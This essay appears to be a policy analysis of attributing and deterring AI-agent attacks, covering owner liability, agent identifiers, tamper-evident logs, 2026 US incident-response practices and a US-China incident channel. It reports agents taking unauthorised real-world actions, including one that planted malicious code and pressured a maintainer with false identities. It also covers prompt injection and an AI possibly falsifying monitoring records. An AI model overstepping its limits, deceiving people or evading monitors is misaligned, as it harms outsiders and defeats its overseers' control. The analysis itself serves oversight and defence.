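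A rule of owner responsibility seems well suited to AI agents. After the accidents of 2026, outsiders had most difficulty establishing whether anyone had ordered the attacks, and under this rule they don't need to. The rule also gives operators a reason to be careful. Suppose an operator's agents have a 10 per cent chance of attacking an outsider each year, and precautions costing 0.5 would cut this to 2 per cent. If the operator has to bear a loss of 10 for any attack, the precautions save it 0.8 a year on average, more than they cost, so it takes them.

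Governments would have to accept the rule for their own agents. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. In 10 of 122 runs in July, agents took unauthorised action in the real world. One tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm. If the maintainer had accepted the code, Britain would have been answerable under the rule for an attack on the project's users, although nobody in the British government wanted one.

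It isn't clear how often this happens in general. The British testers deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so we can't infer the rate in ordinary use from their 8 per cent. Lebanon24, relaying an article sponsored by a security company, mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. A punishment that seems tolerable at this lower rate could mean constant conflict at 8 per cent.

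The size of the punishment is also hard to set. If owners face a penalty of 10 even for accidents, a country could face war over a software bug. If the penalty for an accident is only 3, a deliberate attacker with a prize of 4 will attack and call it an accident. One solution is to make the owner give up whatever its agent obtained, on top of a modest penalty. A deliberate attacker would then lose the prize, while an honest owner would give up nothing it wanted. This would work for stolen money or control of a network, but not for secrets the attacker has already read or a rival's ruined training run.

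Agents also differ from uranium in ways that make ownership a poorer guide to responsibility:

- A thief who takes plutonium leaves a gap in the store. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, and the owner may never notice.
- Several parties can have a hand in one agent. One company trains the model, another adapts it, a third rents out the computers and a fourth sets the task. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies called clear accountability an essential prerequisite for using agents, as Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports, but accountability inside one firm is easier to arrange than along such a chain.
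- An outsider can take over an agent that is running normally by planting instructions in something it reads, a technique called prompt injection. If owners must answer for everything their agents do, a third party could use this to start a quarrel between two rivals without writing any malware of its own.

An owner that expects to be punished if its model is stolen also has a reason to hide the theft, even though potential victims need a prompt warning. A workable rule would have to treat owners who report a theft much more leniently than those who hide one, so people would need to be able to check the reports.

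### Identifiers and sealed logs

Governments and companies could require AI agents to carry identification, rather than reconstruct an attacker's identity afterwards. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes three measures: identifiers that show which agent took part in an interaction, monitoring of agents as they work, and logs of what they did. An identifier could point to the underlying model, the particular copy running, and the people or company behind it. A website could ask for one before letting an agent in.

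An attacker would leave the identifier off, but the scheme would still help in two ways. If services turned away agents without identifiers, an anonymous agent would find it harder to carry out an attack, which is a form of denial. And an innocent party whose agents all carried valid identifiers could use its records to show where they had been. Digital signatures would make the identifiers hard to forge, but anyone who stole the owner's secret key could sign an attack in the owner's name.

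The owner must not be able to rewrite the records undetected. The usual method relies on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data. Even a small change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, and the owner regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outside party. If the owner later alters an old entry, every fingerprint after it changes, and the last one no longer matches the deposit. The outside party can check this without having read the log in the meantime. But the method proves only that nobody has altered the log since the deposit. It can't show that an entry was true when the owner wrote it, or that the owner recorded everything.

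### The American practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The text uses "super intelligence", or SI, the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so it refers to existing systems.

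NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that get around the limits their operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Actions that result from prompt injection or a hidden flaw planted in the model count as instructed. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident the computer system is the target. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that didn't become an incident but could foreseeably have done so.

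| Stage | Some of what the agencies recommend | What it could add to attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Route an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway | A record of what left the test |
| Detect | Plant "canaries", bait that reveals an agent outside its bounds | The operator may know before the victim does |
| Respond | Preserve the model and the environment it ran in | Investigators can examine both later |
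| Recover | Check monitors and logs before restarting agents | Fewer gaps in the next record |
| Report | Tell those affected, and voluntarily inform NIST and the NSA | The victim gets a name |

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Lebanon24 reports that the agencies ask for tamper-resistant logs with trusted timestamps, and a record of actions that an agent attempted but the controls blocked. It also relays a sensible objection to the definition. Investigators usually don't know an agent's aim when an incident begins, so they must start work before they can tell whether they are dealing with a control incident or an attack.

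Preserving a model doesn't ensure that anyone can replay what it did. Participants in a NIST workshop in May noted that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants also wanted better control over the accounts and permissions that agents use. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST now plans to examine how its logging guidance should cover provenance and forensic evidence.

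Slides from the same workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuous exchange of safety lessons from incident reporting, which is formal notice to a government body about a qualifying event. Deterrence needs both, because incident reports identify who was responsible for a particular event, while shared records of near misses would show how often agents misbehave without orders. A victim needs an estimate of that rate to judge whether the next intrusion was deliberate.

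Following the October practices would probably have shortened the confusion over Hugging Face. But they create no new legal duty and apply only to companies that want to cooperate. Those companies would also have to send their reports to the NSA, which spies on foreign governments, so a Chinese company would not accept the arrangement, though an American one might.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

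Rival governments have begun to discuss an emergency line for AI, an idea that the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces to a meeting in California three years earlier. When American officials arrived for talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries still agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Interest revived in the spring of 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

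In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "SI" where Beijing wrote "AI". Neither quoted passage defines "incident". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be on each end of the line.

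In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, describes in more detail what the line would need. A likely reason to use it would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. They would probably need dedicated technical staff.

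Triolo puts the steps in the right order, because a government can't share information it doesn't have. In mid-July even OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Reporting this kind of event is still only voluntary in the United States.

Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, worries most about agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thinks it unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way. A telephone call from a guilty government would sound much the same as one from an innocent one. The caller could offer to switch the agents off, and if the intrusion stopped at that moment, the other side would know whose agents they were. It still wouldn't know whether anyone had ordered the intrusion, because an attacker that already had what it wanted could make the same offer.

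Progress since September has been modest. Shortly before the presidents met again in November, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* listed a direct channel for serious incidents among the talks' unmet goals. At the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

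The most specific result came from Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who said that both sides had agreed to launch no major military operation without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This could matter for attribution. A state that has promised human approval of every major operation can't easily excuse one by claiming that its military AI acted alone, since either somebody approved the attack or the state broke its promise. But the promise doesn't cover agents in a company's test, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

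### Would a covert attacker keep honest records?

An operator planning an attack would rather not keep logs, as the third section noted. The American practices aren't meant to change that, since they deal with actions that nobody ordered. Honest reports can still help expose a dishonest party by accounting for the incidents that were accidents.

Suppose AI agents carry out 100 intrusions in a year, 90 of them accidental and 10 deliberate. If operators admit to none of them, each intrusion has a 10 per cent chance of being deliberate. If operators admit to 80 per cent of the accidents, 28 intrusions remain unexplained, of which 36 per cent are deliberate. To raise that share to the usual threshold of 75 per cent, operators would have to admit to about 96 per cent of the accidents. Silence is therefore strong evidence of intent only where honest reporting is nearly universal, which voluntary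 practices are unlikely to achieve. Even then, the victim would know that the attack was probably deliberate but not who was responsible.

The attacker could respond by reporting its attack as an accident, but it would then lose its anonymity and have to pay under a rule of owner responsibility. It would usually do better to hide its role by saying nothing, so deterrence depends most on whether outsiders can discover what a silent party has left unrecorded.

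Deposited fingerprints would help narrow the list of suspects. After an attack, the victim could ask every suspect to open its log for the hours in question, and the outside party could check each log against its deposited fingerprint. An innocent suspect has good reason to agree. Suppose there are ten suspects, one of them guilty, and the guilty one always refuses. If one in five innocent suspects also refuses because its log contains military or commercial secrets, about two of the nine will refuse, leaving roughly three parties under suspicion instead of ten. That isn't enough to justify retaliation, but intelligence agencies could focus their investigations on the parties that refused.

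A guilty party might open a false log, so something other than the owner has to do the recording. Eurasia Review's article makes this point about a single agent, which must not be able to rewrite the evidence its monitor relies on. It applies equally to a state or a superintelligence that controls its own data centres. Inspectors would need sealed recording devices in the machines and the right to open the devices at random. If they checked a random tenth of the machines, and a covert operation had used 20, they would have an 88 per cent chance of checking at least one of those 20. The inspected party would worry that inspectors were also stealing its designs. The devices would have to come from a maker that both sides trusted, and a superintelligence might find a way to make the devices record false data.

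Inspectors could also compare the total work in the logs with the number of chips and the electricity they used. A large shortfall in logged work would suggest hidden work, so this check would make it hard to train a powerful new system in secret. It wouldn't reveal a single intrusion, because an agent can break into a network using a tiny fraction of one data centre's capacity. It also wouldn't cover data centres unknown to the inspectors.

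Verification mainly changes which act others have to deter. A covert attack may never come to light, but everyone can see a state refuse inspectors or remove a recording device. Governments could penalize the refusal itself without having to work out who was responsible. To work, the penalty would have to exceed the value the state places on being able to attack in secret plus the value it places on protecting its legitimate secrets. A state that values the ability to attack in secret at 2 and its legitimate secrets at 3 would refuse under any penalty below 5. An innocent state with secrets worth 6 would refuse under those penalties too, and governments would then be punishing it for something other than an attack. A state that believed it was months away from a decisive superintelligence might accept almost any penalty to keep its privacy, and its rivals would have to decide how to respond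 when they had seen the refusal but not yet an attack.
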